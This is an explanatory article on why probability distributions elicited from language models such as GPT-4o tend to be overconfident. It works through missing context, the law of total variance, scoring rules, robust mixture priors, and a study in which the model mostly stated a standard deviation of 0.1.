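# Overconfident uncertainty estimates from language models: Gaussian priors and missing context

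## Background: asking a language model for a probability distribution

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can answer a question with a single answer or with a probability distribution, which is a range of possible answers with a weight on each. Statisticians call asking for such a distribution "elicitation", and they practised it on human experts long before language models existed. An elicited prior is a probability distribution that a person or a model gives for an unknown quantity before seeing any data. Priors from language models are often overconfident, meaning that the truth falls outside the stated range more often than the stated probabilities imply. One suspected reason is that the questions leave out facts that the right answer depends on.

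Suppose a user has a table of weather stations with columns for altitude and yearly rainfall. The user gives a language model the column names and asks for the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. The question doesn't name the country. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) use this example in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, and suppose that the correlation might be 0.7 in the United States and 0.6 in Germany. It could differ much more in other countries, and could be near zero or negative where a wet coast is low and the mountains behind it are dry.

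Suppose the model returns a best guess of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

### Gaussian, prior and posterior

Those two numbers, the mean (the centre) and the standard deviation (the width), fully determine a Gaussian, or normal, distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, and 95% within 1.96. The 95% interval is therefore 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or roughly 0.40 to 0.80. Bayesian statisticians call this a credible interval. If the distribution is right, there is a 95% probability that the true correlation lies inside it.

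A Gaussian extends infinitely in both directions, but a correlation must lie between −1 and 1, so Gong and Castro Fernandez cut the curve off at those limits. This hardly matters when the standard deviation is 0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the same mean, about 9% of the probability would otherwise lie above 1.

The prior is only a starting point. Once data arrive, Bayes' rule combines them with the prior, and the updated distribution is the posterior. For Gaussians the rule is a weighted average. Each source of information gets a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard deviation:

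posterior mean = (prior weight × prior mean + data weight × data estimate) / (prior weight + data weight)

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(prior weight + data weight)

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) uses the matrix form of the same rule for regression, where a model supplies a mean and a standard deviation for the effect of each variable. In the rainfall case, suppose 26 stations report and their data show a correlation of 0.2. This estimate has an error of about 0.2, which gives the data a weight of 25. The prior, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a weight of 100. The posterior mean is then 0.52, still close to the model's guess, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If the model had stated a standard deviation of 0.3, the posterior mean would have been 0.32. Stating 0.1 gives the model's guess about as much weight as data from a hundred weather stations, whether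 or not the guess is based on comparable information.

### Why anyone wants such priors

When there are few observations, the prior strongly affects the result, so small-sample statistics is the most obvious use for priors from a language model. Zou and Liu consider the default priors a poor choice because broad ones add almost nothing to the data and narrow ones bias the result in ways that are hard to check. Better priors have traditionally come from experts. Under SHELF, an established protocol, experts receive training, make individual judgements, discuss them as a group and reach a consensus before anyone fits a distribution. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) try models instead because such interviews are slow and expensive. Riegler and Hellton (2025) write in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*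 that even existing knowledge is difficult to turn into a prior objectively.

Forecasters also need distributions, since a decision about a flood barrier depends on the unlikely high-water marks as well as the expected one. The altitude example comes from a third use, the screening of hypotheses. Software can now compute correlations faster than anyone can read them, and one system produced 40,538 from the city of Chicago's public data. Gong and Castro Fernandez use the elicited prior to sort such correlations. One near the centre of the prior is expected, while one far out in the tail may deserve an expert's time. A prior that is too narrow can therefore make an ordinary correlation look surprising. If the rainfall table comes from a country where the correlation is 0.3, the observed value lies three standard deviations from the model's guess, and the software reports a surprise, even though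 the only unexpected thing may be which country the table came from.

### What the standard deviation could refer to

"Standard deviation" has at least three possible meanings in the rainfall question, and they call for different numbers.

The distribution could describe variation among individual cases. Two stations at the same altitude record different amounts of rain, and they would still do so if the correlation between altitude and rainfall were known exactly. This spread is in millimetres of rain and does not belong in a statement about a correlation, although a carelessly worded question can elicit it. When the unknown quantity is an average, such as mean rainfall, the spread of the cases is easier to confuse with uncertainty about their average, because both are in the same units.

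The distribution could describe sampling error, the chance difference between the correlation at a limited number of stations and the correlation across the whole country. If the true correlation is zero and both quantities are normally distributed, this error has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n stations, which is 0.2 for 26 stations and about 0.1 for 100. The error is somewhat smaller for strong correlations.

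It could instead describe uncertainty about the true value. The country-wide correlation is one fixed number, and whoever answers the question does not know it. The number of stations in the table should not affect how large this uncertainty is.

A prior for the country-wide correlation should include only the uncertainty about the true value. A prior for the correlation in this table should include both that uncertainty and the sampling error. If the two are independent, their variances add, so standard deviations of 0.2 for the uncertainty and 0.1 for the sampling error give a total of √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.22. Sampling error alone is not enough in either case unless the true value is already known.

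Researchers' prompts differ in how clearly they specify which kind of uncertainty the model should report. Gong and Castro Fernandez ask only for the standard deviation "as a measure of uncertainty". Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, tell the model to express uncertainty about the population-level value, "not the variation across individual observations". In one question, Hobor and colleagues ask for a "95% confidence interval", which in classical statistics describes sampling error, but they assess the replies as credible intervals. Some answers that look overconfident could therefore be correct answers to a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

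### Missing context and the two kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, where no further information can improve on a prediction of 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. In the rainfall case, the chance involved in which stations are in the table is aleatoric, and doubt about the country's true correlation is epistemic.

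The unnamed country is an example of missing context, a fact that the right answer depends on but the question omits. Missing context is common outside statistics too. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, give the example of when the first Harry Potter film came out, which varies by country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, are ambiguous in this way.

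Gong and Castro Fernandez class missing context as epistemic, because a better description of the table would reduce the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, instead calls an underspecified question "inherently aleatoric", because even a perfect model could not resolve it. Kirchhof and colleagues think neither label strictly fits. The uncertainty looks irreducible at any fixed point in a conversation because the missing fact is unavailable, but the model could reduce it by asking a follow-up question.

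The disagreement is mostly about whether the wording of the question is held fixed. If it is, the country is effectively random. In practice, somebody usually knows where the table came from and could add the country to the question, so the epistemic label is more useful. The objection is right that this uncertainty differs from ordinary ignorance, because more training would not remove it. A model could have learned the rainfall records of every country and still be unable to tell which of them applies. Under either label, as long as the country is unknown, the prior's stated width has to allow for the different countries it could be.

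### Four ways to get a distribution out of a model

The most direct way to get a distribution from a model is to ask for the distribution's parameters, as in the reply of 0.6 and 0.1. Zou and Liu ask the model to answer as an expert statistician and give a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each variable. Renda and colleagues also let the model choose between a Gaussian, a lognormal (for positive quantities with a long upper tail, such as prices) and a beta distribution (for proportions). When the answer is a choice from a list, the model can write out a probability for each option. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, did this for 300 possible destination airports.

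A researcher can instead ask for quantiles, the values below which a given share of the probability lies. Renda and colleagues also tried this, using the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. For the Gaussian in the rainfall example, these are 0.44, 0.53, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.76. Hobor and colleagues use a shorter version, asking for a best guess with a lower and an upper bound.

Unlike both of these methods, repeated sampling does not rely on what the model states about its own uncertainty. The researcher asks for a single number many times and treats the spread of the replies as the distribution. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) drew 100 answers for each series of numbers that they asked a model to continue. They point out that this takes a lot of computation, because a model produces text in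 small pieces called tokens, a number usually takes several, and every token requires another pass through the model. The spread also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. And if a model returns 0.6 every time, the replies show no spread, even though the question never named the country.

The last method uses the token probabilities directly. Before producing each token, a short piece of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose that after "0." it gives a probability of 0.5 to "6", 0.3 to "7" and 0.2 to "5", and that the number ends after that digit. These probabilities form a distribution over correlations with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.07. For longer numbers, one multiplies the probabilities along each sequence of tokens. Gong and Castro Fernandez also add together the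 probabilities of different spellings of the same value, such as "0.65" and ".65". The method avoids repeated sampling but requires access to the token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

Nothing guarantees that the four methods agree, even for one model and one question.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. For 95% intervals, it should be about 95%. If a researcher asks for 95% intervals for the correlations in 100 tables and only 60 contain the true value, coverage is 60% and the model is overconfident. Coverage alone doesn't show whether the intervals are too narrow, in the wrong place, or both. It also doesn't measure precision, so intervals from −1 to 1 would have 100% coverage even though they are useless to the researcher.

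Scoring rules evaluate the whole distribution, assigning it a penalty once the truth is known. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains their most important property, which is being proper. A rule is proper if forecasters can never expect to lower their penalty by stating something other than what they believe. Two proper rules recur in research on elicited priors.

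The negative log density is −log p(y), where p(y) is the height of the stated curve at the true value y. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it equals log(σ√(2π)) + z²/2, where z is the distance between the truth and the mean in standard deviations. Suppose the model gives a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for a correlation. If the true correlation is 0.7, the answer scores −0.88, which is negative because the curve is higher than 1 at that point. If the truth is 0.3, it scores 3.12. A flat prior from −1 to 1, which treats all correlations as equally likely, always scores 0.69. The model's score is therefore lower, and so better, than the flat prior's when the truth is within about two standard deviations of the mean, and worse beyond that.

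The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, starts from the cumulative curve F(x), the probability that the stated distribution gives to values up to x. It compares this curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the truth, squares the gap, and adds up the squares over all x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The score has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. *Distributional regression with reject option* (Dombry and Zaoui, 2025) gives a formula for Gaussians that needs no integration: σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The model's answer scores 0.060 if the truth is 0.7 and 0.244 if it is 0.3.

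The two rules treat a narrow prior quite differently, as a second answer with the same mean and twice the width makes clear.

| Stated mean and standard deviation | True correlation | Inside the 95% interval? | Negative log density | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.7 | yes | −0.88 | 0.060 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.7 | yes | −0.57 | 0.066 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.3 | no | 3.12 | 0.244 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.3 | yes | 0.43 | 0.199 |

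When the guess is good, the wider prior worsens the score only slightly under either rule. When the guess is poor, doubling the width removes most of the log penalty but less than a fifth of the CRPS. The log penalty grows with the square of the distance from the mean, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance. A study that reports only the CRPS can therefore make a badly overconfident prior look slightly inaccurate.

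## Theory: how a Gaussian of fixed width fails when context is missing

The law of total variance shows how wide a prior should be when the question leaves out the country. It holds for distributions of any shape, so it also helps distinguish an error in the stated width from an error in assuming a Gaussian.

### The law of total variance

Let Y be the unknown quantity, such as the correlation between altitude and rainfall, and let C be the missing context, such as the country. Write m(C) for the expected value of Y in context C, and m for the average of m(C) over all the contexts that the question leaves open, each weighted by its probability. Then

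Y − m = (Y − m(C)) + (m(C) − m)

The variance of Y is the average square of the left-hand side. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Within any one context, m(C) − m is a fixed number and Y − m(C) averages to zero, so the product also averages to zero and drops out. This leaves

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

or, in words,

total variance = average within-context variance + between-context variance

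The within-context variance is the uncertainty that would remain if the country were specified. The between-context variance is the variance of the expected correlation across countries. If the stated variance includes only the within-context variance, it is too small by exactly the between-context variance. Better knowledge of each country shrinks only the within-context variance, so it makes a model that doesn't account for the missing context more overconfident.

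Questions often omit several facts at once. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, apply the law of total variance repeatedly. In the rainfall case this would give separate terms for differences between countries, differences between years within a country, and the remaining uncertainty. The total is the same however one divides it. They also explain that the between-context term is negligible if the expected value hardly changes across the likely alternatives, and dominates if the uncertainty within each alternative is small. Rubin's rules, a standard way of combining analyses of incomplete data, similarly add a within and a between variance.

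### How much the missing country matters

Suppose that the uncertainty within each country has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the model outputs a Gaussian of that width, centred on the average of the countries. Gong and Castro Fernandez assume a correlation of 0.7 for the United States and 0.6 for Germany. If the two countries are equally likely, the average is 0.65 and the 95% interval runs from 0.454 to 0.846. Because the country is left out, this interval contains the true correlation only 92% of the time, three percentage points less than it should, whichever country the table comes from. The between-context variance is 0.05², or 0.0025, which brings the total variance to 0.0125 and the correct standard deviation to 0.112.

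Adding a hypothetical third country, equally likely, with an expected correlation of −0.1 lowers the average to 0.4, and the interval now runs from 0.204 to 0.596. It contains the true value for 15% of American tables, 48% of German ones and 0.1% of those from the third country, or 21% overall. The between-context variance is now 0.127, more than twelve times the within-context variance, and the correct standard deviation is 0.37.

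What matters is the distance between the contexts compared with the stated width. For two equally likely contexts and a stated width of 0.1, the figures are:

| Distance between the two contexts | Correct standard deviation | Coverage of the stated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.112 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0.141 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0.224 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 0.316 | 15% |

Missing context does serious harm only when the contexts differ by more than the stated width. A question about the correlation between the lengths of people's left and right feet could probably omit the country safely. To attribute an overconfident answer to missing context, one therefore has to know how far the missing fact would move the answer. The American and German correlations are too close together to cause much overconfidence, so explaining badly overconfident priors this way requires contexts that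 lie further apart.

### Answering for a single context

A model might answer for one country, without naming it, rather than average over them all. That country might be the one its training text covers best. Suppose the model gives a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which would be right for the United States. Coverage is then 89% if the table could be American or German, and 59% if it could also come from the third country.

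That 59% is much better than the 21% for the Gaussian centred on the average, because the model is right whenever the table is American and not far off when it is German. For the third country it is almost never right, and it misses by eight standard deviations. That miss gives the single-country answer a worse average negative log density, 9.95 compared with 5.45 for the Gaussian centred on the average. Both are far worse than the 0.69 of a flat prior.

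Forecasters of the oil price made this mistake on a large scale. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Their report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, calculates that the ten models under this scenario implied a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Anyone who relied on that range in effect gave no weight to the other eleven scenarios, one of which was fairly similar to what happened. Draper quotes an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on such forecasts.

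Draper applies the law of total variance, treating the scenarios and models as contexts. He gives each scenario a probability and adds an assumed forecasting error, which the original group had not tried to assess. The total variance is 895, of which 354 comes from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models within a scenario, and 178 from forecasting error. The standard deviation is about $30. The 1% point of the new distribution is $14, so a price as low as the actual one is still improbable, but the forecast had practically excluded it before Draper included the other scenarios.

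A sizeable between-context term does not always change the decision. Draper also reanalyses the data available the night before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, to estimate the probability of damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets at the forecast launch temperature of 31°F. An earlier analysis used one statistical model, and its 90% interval for this probability started at 0.5. Averaging over six models lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.33, and differences between the models account for about 30% of the variance. The risk of launching is unacceptable in both analyses.

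### Prediction intervals for a new setting

Statisticians who combine medical studies have a standard way of including the between-context term. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect of a treatment differs from study to study, because the patients, doses and methods differ. It can report an interval for the average effect, or a prediction interval for the true effect in a new study of the same kind. The usual prediction interval, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* sets out, is

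average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier slightly larger than 1.96 unless there are very few studies.

*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) analyses 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks, compared with healthy people. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from 0.19 to 0.53, in units of the standard deviation between people. The interval for a new study runs from −0.01 to 0.74. It is wider because it includes τ², the variance of the true difference between studies, which is 0.022. The interval for the average reflects only the squared standard error, about 0.0075, so it leaves out most of the variance relevant to a new study. When a user asks a language model about a correlation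 in a table from an unnamed country, the table is like the new study. The model's stated width therefore needs to include the variation between countries as well as its uncertainty about the typical correlation.

Readers can't tell from the mean and its standard error whether the between-context term is large. Higgins and colleagues show this by comparing eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein given to critically ill patients, with 80 invented studies. The real trials agree closely and the invented ones disagree widely, yet both sets have the same mean and standard error. Similarly, a model could reply "0.6 and 0.1" to both a well-specified question and a very vague one.

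Even the right formula can give a poor interval, because the spread between contexts must be estimated. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulate prediction intervals and find that coverage varies widely when there are few studies. Most intervals contain nearly all the true effects but a minority contain far fewer, so average coverage can be close to 95% even though no particular interval can be relied on to reach it. A language model that knew the correlation in only three or four countries would have a similar problem, even if it fully allowed for the missing name.

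### Faults of width, shape and responsiveness

The Gaussian with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is too narrow for the three countries. Raising the standard deviation to the correct 0.37 gives a 95% interval from −0.32 to 1.12, or to 1 if the curve is cut off at the largest possible correlation. Coverage rises from 21% to 99.6%, which is above the intended 95%.

The widened Gaussian still has the wrong shape. The true distribution has one hump around 0.65, where the American and German values overlap, and another around −0.1. The Gaussian peaks between them, at 0.4. It gives 29% of its probability to correlations between 0.1 and 0.4, although fewer than 2% of tables would have one in that range. It also puts the chance of a negative correlation at 14%, when the true figure is 28%. For some users, the sign matters most. In medicine, *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*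 (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show whether a treatment is "always helpful or sometimes harmful", which is to report the expected share of comparable studies with relevant benefit or harm alongside the prediction interval. A researcher could similarly ask a model in what share of countries the correlation would be negative.

A third fault appears only across several questions. Imagine a test in which half the questions name the country, so that the correct standard deviation is 0.1, and half leave open which of the three countries is meant, so that it is 0.37. Suppose that the model always gives the correct mean and the same standard deviation. The constant that minimises the average log penalty is the square root of the average variance, or 0.27. With this width, the 95% intervals contain the true value essentially every time when the question names the country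 and 87% of the time when it does not. Overall coverage is 93.5%, close to the intended 95%, even though the intervals are nearly three times too wide for half the questions and too narrow for the other half.

Average coverage cannot show whether the stated width changes with the question. Testing this requires comparing the widths stated for questions that supply the context with those stated for questions that omit it.

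### The case for the Gaussian

Among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. In that sense, choosing a Gaussian adds the least information beyond those two numbers, which is a good argument that its shape is not the problem.

To prove this, let p be any density with mean m and variance σ², and let g be the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The average of log(p/g) under p is never negative, so the entropy of p, which is the average of −log p, cannot exceed the average of −log g under p. For a Gaussian, −log g(y) equals log(σ√(2π)) + (y − m)²/(2σ²). Since (y − m)² averages to σ² under p, the average of −log g is log(σ√(2π)) + ½ whatever the shape of p. This is also the entropy of g, so no other distribution with the same mean and variance has higher entropy.

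The proof also shows that a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance has an expected negative log density of log(σ√(2π)) + ½, whatever the shape of the true distribution. For the three countries this is 0.42, ignoring the cut-off at ±1, compared with 5.45 for the narrow Gaussian and about −0.17 for the true two-humped distribution. Correcting the variance therefore removes about nine tenths of the difference between the narrow Gaussian and the true distribution, and correcting the shape removes the rest.

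Coverage has a weaker guarantee. By Chebyshev's inequality, which Higgins and colleagues also discuss, at most 1/t² of any distribution lies more than t standard deviations from its mean. If the mean and variance are right, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the mean must therefore contain at least 74% of the true values. That is well below 95%, but it means a wrong shape alone could not reduce coverage to 21%.

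The eating-disorder studies give some practical support. A Bayesian analysis that assumed normally distributed true effects gave a prediction interval of −0.12 to 0.84. Replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, gave −0.16 to 0.89. Keeping the normal distribution but changing the prior for the between-study variance had a larger effect, giving −0.008 to 0.73. This evidence is limited because both distributions have a single peak, so comparing them reveals little about contexts that form separate clusters. Higgins and colleagues call normality a strong assumption that people usually make without convincing evidence.

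The entropy argument is also conditional, because the Gaussian is the least committal choice only if the mean and variance are all that one knows. Someone who can name the three countries and their likely correlations knows more than that, and loses information by reporting only two numbers. The argument also takes the variance as given, so it does not justify a standard deviation of 0.1 when the correct value is 0.37. In the three-country case, the wrong variance causes most of the error, though the shape of the distribution becomes more important once data arrive.

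### What happens when data disagree with the prior

Suppose the model answers for the United States, giving a prior with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The stations in the table then show a correlation of 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1. The prior and the data have equal weight, so the posterior mean is 0.4 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.1/√2, or about 0.071. The 95% interval, 0.26 to 0.54, excludes both the model's guess of 0.7 and the observed value of 0.1.

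If the data had shown 0.7, matching the prior exactly, the posterior standard deviation would also have been 0.071. It depends only on the two weights, so the distance between the prior and the data does not affect it. A reader who saw only the posterior would have no hint that anything was wrong.

Statisticians call such a disagreement prior-data conflict. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) describes it as a case where external information and the data at hand are not aligned. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) measures it by how probable data this far from the prior would be if the prior were right. Here, the difference between prior and data should have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.141. The observed difference of 0.6 is more than four times as large, which would happen about once in 45,000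 tables. A much more likely explanation is that the table comes from outside the United States.

The compromise at 0.4 results from the Gaussian's thin tails. The slope of its log density, which determines how strongly the prior shifts the estimate, grows in proportion to the distance from the mean, so the prior moves the posterior by the same fraction of that distance however far away the data lie. With a heavy-tailed prior such as Student's t, the slope rises at first and then falls towards zero, so the prior has almost no influence when it conflicts severely with the data.

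In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of work on this behaviour, to which Philip Dawid was an early contributor. They argue that a compromise is unrealistic when it contradicts both sources of information. Heavy-tailed models typically favour one source and reject the other, wholly or partly, as the conflict becomes more extreme. O'Hagan and Pericchi acknowledge that the formal proofs cover fairly simple models, not the more complex ones in routine use.

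Either the prior or the data model can have heavy tails, so the modeller must decide which source to reject when they conflict. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) gives heavy tails to the prior, assuming that the data are trustworthy and the data model is right. This is reasonable when the country is missing, because the stations in the table are in the right country, while the prior may describe another one. It would be a poor choice if faulty rain gauges were the more likely problem.

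### Robust mixture priors

A simple way to get heavier tails is to mix the original prior with a much wider one. For example, the mixture could be 80% a Gaussian with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1, and 20% a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Designers of clinical trials use this construction when they borrow results from earlier trials. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes the weight on the wider part, here 20%, as the prior probability that the borrowed information is not relevant to the new trial. In the rainfall case, it is the probability that the table comes from a country where the model's guess does not apply.

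Bayes' rule updates each component separately and also updates their shares, in proportion to how well each component predicted the data. With an estimate of 0.1, the probability density of the data is 0.00035 under the narrow component and 0.77 under the wide one. The narrow component's share falls from 80% to 0.2%, and the posterior mean is 0.10. The results for three possible estimates, each with a standard error of 0.1, are:

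| Correlation in the data | Posterior mean and standard deviation, Gaussian prior | Posterior mean and standard deviation, mixture prior | Share left to the narrow component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 and 0.071 | 0.70 and 0.072 | 97% |
| 0.4 | 0.55 and 0.071 | 0.50 and 0.112 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 and 0.071 | 0.10 and 0.099 | 0.2% |

When the data agree with the guess, the mixture loses almost no precision. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* names this as a requirement for any heavy-tailed replacement. The posterior is widest for the middle estimate, which leaves it unclear whether the model's guess applies. Its standard deviation there is 0.112, larger than the 0.1 that the data alone would give. Doubt about the context widens the posterior, which cannot happen with a single Gaussian and a known standard error.

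A correctly widened Gaussian handles the conflict nearly as well as the mixture. With a prior mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.37, an estimate of 0.1 gives a posterior mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.097. With an estimate of 0.7, the widened Gaussian's posterior standard deviation is still 0.097, compared with 0.072 for the mixture, because the widened prior adds little information even when the model's guess was good. A mixture with one component for each of the three countries handles the conflict better than either. An estimate of 0.1 then largely identifies the missing context, moving more than 99% of the probability to the third country and giving a posterior mean of 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.075. A user could ask a language model to list the countries and build such a mixture itself, but the result would depend on whether the list included the right country.

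Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi observe that people can have substantial prior information about a quantity's location and scale but very little about its tails, even though the tails decide the result when the prior and the data conflict. They suggest calling conventional light-tailed priors "dogmatic". A researcher who asks a language model only for a mean and a standard deviation learns nothing about the tails, then makes them thin by choosing a Gaussian. The resulting prior may contain near-certainty that the model never expressed.

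There is no agreed way to choose the width and weight of the wide component. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for turning expert judgements into priors, uses a weight of 20% in its worked example. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* includes a method that picks the smallest weight at which the data no longer conflict with the prior. This method leaves the original prior unchanged when there is no conflict, but it makes the prior depend on the data, even though the prior was supposed to be set before the data were seen.

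*Model averaging for robust extrapolation in evidence synthesis* (2018) warns that the wide component has to be realistic, and predicts uneven coverage even then. Intervals should contain the truth more often than stated when the narrow component is right, and less often when the wide one is. The tables from unusual countries would therefore still have too little coverage. For the oil forecasts, Draper similarly considered reserving some probability for an "other" scenario that nobody had listed. He concluded that the problem of how much probability to reserve and where to put it has no solution.

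## The correlation experiment: one standard deviation for almost every question

The examples so far have assumed a model that gives the same standard deviation whether or not the question names the country. The main evidence that a real model does this comes from the study behind the rainfall example, which Gong and Castro Fernandez presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o about 2,096 pairs of variables from real tables and compared its answers with the correlations in the data.

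### A Gaussian prior that scores worse than no prior

The prompt for the Gaussian prior adapted the format of AutoElicit, a method for eliciting regression priors. It included the names of the two columns and their table, along with descriptions of the dataset and each column. The instructions were to give the correlation and a nonzero standard deviation. The questions therefore included a fair amount of context, and what was missing depended on how thoroughly someone had described the table.

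GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 1,552 of the 2,096 pairs, or 74%. Across the whole benchmark, the stated intervals contained the true correlation only 49.1% of the time.

The average negative log density, which Gong and Castro Fernandez call "information content", was 4.10, compared with 0.69 for a flat prior. This means the Gaussian gave the true correlation a density about thirty times lower, on (geometric) average, than the flat prior did, so a user would have done better to use the flat prior. The model's guesses were still informative. A second prior that the researchers built from GPT-4o's output got the sign right for 78.8% of the pairs and was off by 0.26 on average.

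If the Gaussian's means also missed by about 0.26 on average, that would be enough to explain the poor coverage. With the usual standard deviation of 0.1, the interval of ±0.196 would contain 45% of the errors if they were normally distributed, and 53% if they followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The observed coverage lies between the two.

### Random column names and a sample of 100

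Gong and Castro Fernandez tested GPT-4o without useful context by making up 50 pairs of columns with random names such as "abc123" and "xzy987". GPT-4o predicted a correlation of exactly zero for every pair and gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 46 of them. Taken literally, these numbers imply a chance of less than one in a million that the correlation is beyond 0.5 in either direction, which nobody could know about two unidentified columns. About 8% of the correlations in the benchmark are stronger than 0.95, assuming that the flat prior's 95% interval, which covers 92.3% of them, runs from −0.95 to 0.95.

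The researchers suspected that 0.1 came from an assumed sample size, because it matches the sampling error in a table of 100 rows. The formula for that error, 1/√(n − 1), follows from the density of the correlation r in a sample of n rows when the two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed:

f(r) = Γ((n − 1)/2) / (√π Γ((n − 2)/2)) × (1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The curve is symmetric about zero, so its variance is simply the average of r². Under this density, r² follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which gives

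Var(r) = (1/2) / ((n − 1)/2) = 1/(n − 1)

For 100 rows, the standard deviation is 1/√99, or 0.1005. When asked which sample size it was assuming, GPT-4o answered 100 in all 50 cases.

Gong and Castro Fernandez conclude that GPT-4o's stated width describes sampling error, meaning how far the correlation in a table of 100 rows would differ by chance from a fixed true correlation. Such a width leaves out the between-context part of the total variance, so it should not grow when the question becomes vaguer.

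### Sampling error or a round number

A standard deviation of 0.1 matches the sampling error from 100 rows only when the true correlation is near zero. In reasonably large samples, the sampling error is about (1 − ρ²)/√(n − 1), where ρ is the true correlation and n is the number of rows.

| Predicted correlation | Sampling error with 100 rows | Rows needed for a sampling error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
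| 0 | 0.101 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | about 5 |

If GPT-4o had calculated the sampling error for 100 rows, it would have stated about 0.06 for a predicted correlation of 0.6 and about 0.02 for 0.9. Given their accuracy, many of its predictions must have been well away from zero, yet three quarters of the standard deviations were 0.1. A preference for a small round number explains this more simply, although the model could also have applied the sampling error formula for zero correlation to every question, which gives 0.1 for 100 rows.

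The reply of 100 is also weak evidence. The question presupposes that the model based its number on some sample size, but a model that produced 0.1 out of habit could still name the round sample size that makes 0.1 correct. Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, warn that a model's explanation of its answer can be an after-the-fact rationalisation. They recommend measuring how a model behaves, as one would with a subject in an experiment, rather than relying on its account of itself.

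The estimate for the randomly named columns might be reasonable. Names like "abc123" and "xzy987" look like the output of a random-number generator, and two columns of random numbers have a true correlation of zero. In a table of 100 such rows, "zero, give or take 0.1" would be right. The probe can't distinguish overconfidence from a sensible guess about where such names come from.

The prompt also doesn't make clear which uncertainty GPT-4o should report. The phrase "confidence in the predicted correlation" suggests what the researchers meant. But the target is the correlation in one particular table, so a correct answer includes sampling error, and the standard prompt has no field for the number of rows. The sample size is therefore also missing context, and GPT-4o may have assumed 100 rows.

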